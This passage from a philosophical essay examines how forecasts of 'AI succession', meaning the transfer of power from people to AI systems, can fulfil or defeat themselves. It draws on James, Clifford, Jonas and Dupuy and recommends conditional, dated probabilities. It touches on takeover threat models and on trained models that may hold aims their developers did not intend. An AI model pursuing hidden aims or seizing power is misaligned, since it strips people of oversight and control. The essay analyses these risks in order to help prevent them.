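A single person's belief about succession hardly ever fulfils itself. With moderate feedback, if one of 100,000 people whose choices matter went from complete disbelief to certainty, the probability of succession would rise by only one in 200,000. If her evidence supports 60 per cent, it will still do so whatever she believes, so any other estimate would be a mistake, though she can still choose how to respond to that probability.

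The public can have some choice in what it collectively believes if the feedback from belief to outcome is strong. Evidence about the technology would then not favour a 20 per cent chance of succession over a 95 per cent chance, and the public would have good reason to prefer the belief that makes succession unlikely. With moderate or weak feedback, only one shared belief would be correct, so the public would have no such choice.

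A public also can't make up its mind the way Tamsin can. Its expectations change when people see others act, for example when two governments let inspectors into each other's data centres. If people then think AI succession is less likely, they are responding to evidence, which is a much safer way to reach the better belief than hoping.

Some individuals do have Velleman's freedom over part of the outcome. If someone who controls an AI company says that it won't train a stronger model until outsiders have tested the current one, her statement will be true because she has decided to make it true. She doesn't have to use industry trends to predict what her company will do.

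### Wishful thinking

James's argument can look like permission to believe anything pleasant. He was answering the English mathematician W. K. Clifford. In Clifford's example, a shipowner believed without enough evidence that his ship was seaworthy, and it sank with everyone aboard. As the University of Notre Dame's *Is it ever ok to believe something without sufficient evidence?* explains, Clifford held the owner responsible for the deaths and thought it immoral to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

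James's restriction rules out the shipowner's case, because trusting a ship does not make it safer. Many questions about AI are like this. Developers' beliefs do not change whether a trained model has aims they did not intend, and developers who assume it has none will probably test it less. Whether a treaty will last is more like the climber's leap, since each government's confidence in the treaty helps keep the other in it. Even then, inspections would be a better basis for that confidence than optimism.

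James's climber can escape only by leaping, but a climber with another option must also decide whether to leap. Suppose he would land safely half the time if confident and only a fifth of the time if doubtful, but rescuers have a 70 per cent chance of reaching him if he stays where he is. He should stay, even though confidence more than doubles his chance of landing. He needs to compare the options coolly, including how well he would jump if he were confident, and work up his courage only if he decides to jump. Governments considering a halt to AI development could likewise estimate p(R) for a wholehearted effort, decide whether to make one, and only then commit to it.

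Effort often doesn't require James's kind of faith. A surgeon can give her full attention to an operation that she expects to fail three times out of four, provided she thinks it improves the patient's chances. Similarly, a forecaster can honestly say that succession is likely without implying that work against it is pointless, as long as she also says how much difference she thinks the work would make.

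### Prophecies made to be averted

Instead of James's confidence, some writers recommend predicting the worst in order to prevent it. The German philosopher Hans Jonas wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be very unjust to mock alarmists when things had not turned out so badly, since their warning might have been the reason.

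The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, agrees with Jonas but thinks ordinary warnings are too weak. In his view, people fail to act on catastrophes more because they can't believe what they know than because they are uncertain. Dupuy cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before Germany declared war on France in 1914, war had seemed to him both probable and impossible.

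Dupuy illustrates his remedy with a parable by Günther Anders. Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, as if in mourning. A crowd asks who has died. He answers that they have, and when they ask when it happened, he says, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

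Dupuy calls his approach "enlightened doomsaying". An ordinary warning describes only what would happen if nobody took precautions, so people can tell themselves that things will turn out differently. Dupuy wants them to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, so that it feels real enough to act on. His model is French economic planning under Pierre Massé, which tried to produce a picture of the future that people would want and find credible enough to bring about, whereas a doomsayer needs a picture repulsive enough to make people prevent it.

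The doomsayer's version seems to contradict itself, because if people prevent the catastrophe, it was never fixed. Dupuy answers by adding "barring an accident", which leaves the catastrophe a small probability, ε. He argues that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε because it may fail with probability ε.

A forecast of risk can stay true because people take it seriously. Suppose people who put the risk of disaster at 5 per cent work just hard enough to keep it there, while people who put it at zero relax and let it rise. Dupuy goes further, comparing the future to a quantum system in two states at once and saying that the accident is actual, not merely possible. But a public that took the 5 per cent seriously would take the same precautions without this theory of time. According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), which examines Dupuy's theory in detail, he requires a metaphysics to be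 consistent and useful, but not to be true.

That standard is a problem for an honest forecaster. If she thinks succession has a 60 per cent chance and announces that it is fated, she is lying, even if her motives are good. Noah's carpenter seems to have understood that the prophecy was meant to fail, but a newspaper reader might not. People who found out she had lied would have reason to ignore her next warning.

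Jonas's defence of alarmists also has a weakness. Someone whose warning was groundless can use it too, because the disaster doesn't happen in either case. People can tell a groundless warning from one that worked only if the forecaster said beforehand what would prevent the disaster and they can check whether anyone did it.

### When predictions of doom rouse people

People can call something inevitable and still work hard against it. *Living with Uncertainty*, which applies Dupuy's ideas to nanotechnology, quotes Sir John Stevens, then head of London's Metropolitan Police, who said in March 2004 that there was an inevitability that some terrorist attack would get through, but that his job was to make sure it didn't. His position makes sense for a long series of plots. If the police have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each plot, the chance that at least one of 60 plots succeeds is also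 about 95 per cent, but that is no reason to stop trying. Gradual succession might resemble this, since people could refuse many separate transfers of power, but a sudden takeover would not, because a single failure would be enough.

*Living with Uncertainty* also warns that people become paralysed when the future they expect looks "irreparably catastrophic". It cites the researcher David Fleming, who found that communities seem to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. Noah's carpenter had a solution to offer because he knew how to build things. *Diabolical Diagramming* adds that doomsaying requires many people to coordinate, including powerful people who profit from the present course. It gives the fossil fuel industry as an example and suggests that the strength of such opposition could itself discourage people. AI companies with hundreds of billions of dollars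 at stake could have the same effect.

A defender of the prudential case might say the carpenter supports it, because building an ark prepares for a flood but does not prevent it. The carpenter hoped to make false the prediction that nobody would survive. The prophet Jonah, another of Dupuy's examples, is a better model for prevention. He told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, and they repented and God spared it. Dupuy thinks Jonah had at first run away from the task because he foresaw that the city would be spared and he would become a false prophet. If the Ninevites had believed the city's fall was settled, they would have prepared to leave instead of repenting.

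Whether a prediction rouses or discourages people depends partly on what they learn from it. In the earlier stag hunt, a government would hold back only if it thought its rival was more than two thirds likely to do the same. A warning that nobody could control the resulting machines might lower both of the payoffs from racing by 1, which would reduce that threshold to one third. A government that thought its rival was 60 per cent likely to hold back would race before the warning but hold back after it. But if the speaker added that nobody will ever stop, and the government's estimate fell to 20 per cent, it would race.

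A speaker can therefore undo a good warning about the consequences by carelessly predicting what other people will do. This fits the pandemic experiment, in which readers of the hopeful essay ended up more willing to act than readers of the fatalistic one.

### Reporting a high probability without defeatism

Climate scientists already publish forecasts that depend on what people do. *Diabolical Diagramming* describes a chart from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of several paths for warming over this century, each for a different set of policy commitments. Dupuy writes that projections for 2100 ranged from two to six degrees Celsius, and that half of this uncertainty came from not knowing what people would do about emissions. A single average of the projections would hide how much warming depends on those choices.

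A forecaster of succession can likewise give p(R) and p(W) separately. A single figure of 80 per cent might combine 50 per cent with a serious preventive effort and 95 per cent if humanity welcomes succession, with a one in three chance of the effort. Another forecaster could arrive at 80 per cent from 78 per cent with effort and 81 per cent without it. Despite giving the same overall figure, the two would disagree about how much a preventive effort would reduce the chance of succession.

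The forecaster has to say what she counts as a serious effort, since a six-week delay and an inspected treaty would have very different effects. If she thinks such an effort is unlikely, she should say that too, or her audience will be too hopeful. Her p(R) will be rough because nobody has yet seen such an effort, so giving a range of 30 to 70 per cent may be more honest than giving a single figure of 50.

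Giving a date with a forecast prevents another misunderstanding. Someone who calls succession inevitable may mean within a century, while their audience thinks they mean within ten years. If the chance of succession is 5 per cent each year, it is about 40 per cent over ten years and more than 99 per cent over a century. If effort reduced the yearly chance to 1 per cent, those chances would fall to about 10 per cent and 63 per cent.

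It also helps to name the people whose actions the forecast is about. "AI will take over military decisions" leaves out the generals and ministers who would have to allow it. Voters and diplomats know whom to ask to refuse if the forecaster says instead that the American and Chinese defence ministries will let AI systems choose targets. Naming the actors is easier for AI than for many technologies because few companies and countries are at the frontier of development, a point *On Inevitability* stresses.

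Finally, a forecaster can recommend preparing for AI succession in case prevention fails, while still recommending efforts to prevent it. Some preparations, such as income support for people who lose their jobs to machines, would be useful whether or not succession happened. Others might help bring it about. For example, a country that gave AI systems the right to own companies, hoping for better treatment later, would give them some of the power it was afraid of losing. The forecaster should say which preparations she means and which preventive efforts she wants to continue.

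Journalists may still print only the largest number. She can make that harder by putting each condition in the same sentence as its figure: "95 per cent if nobody limits AI, 50 per cent if the United States and China do."

### Rewriting a claim of inevitability

Barnett and colleagues write that "Autonomous agents that fully substitute for human labor will inevitably be created". The sentence gives no date or probability, and it doesn't mention who will create the agents, although the writers run a company that is trying to. It is a claim about automation, not succession, but it can be rewritten in the same way. With invented figures, which are not the founders' own, it might become:

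> If governments let companies build and sell whatever they can, we think there is a 90 per cent chance that by 2045 AI companies, perhaps including ours, will sell systems that can do almost any job without human help. If the United States and China agree by 2030 to ban such systems and inspect each other's data centres, we put the chance at 50 per cent by 2045 and 80 per cent by 2100. We think there is only a 10 per cent chance that they will agree. While they negotiate, governments should also plan for people who may lose their jobs. These estimates do not cover whether machines that did all the work would also take power.

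The founders could stay almost as confident, since these figures still put the chance of full automation by 2045 at about 86 per cent. But readers could now see that an agreement would lower the chance by 40 percentage points, and they could dispute each figure separately.

If the founders think an agreement would make almost no difference, they can replace the example's 50 per cent with 89. They would then be claiming inevitability in the sense the prudential case needs, though about automation. They would also have to explain why companies under inspection would build the same machines by the same date. Their history of technology supports a high figure for 2100 more than one for 2045, because they accept that people can delay a technology even if they can't forgo it.
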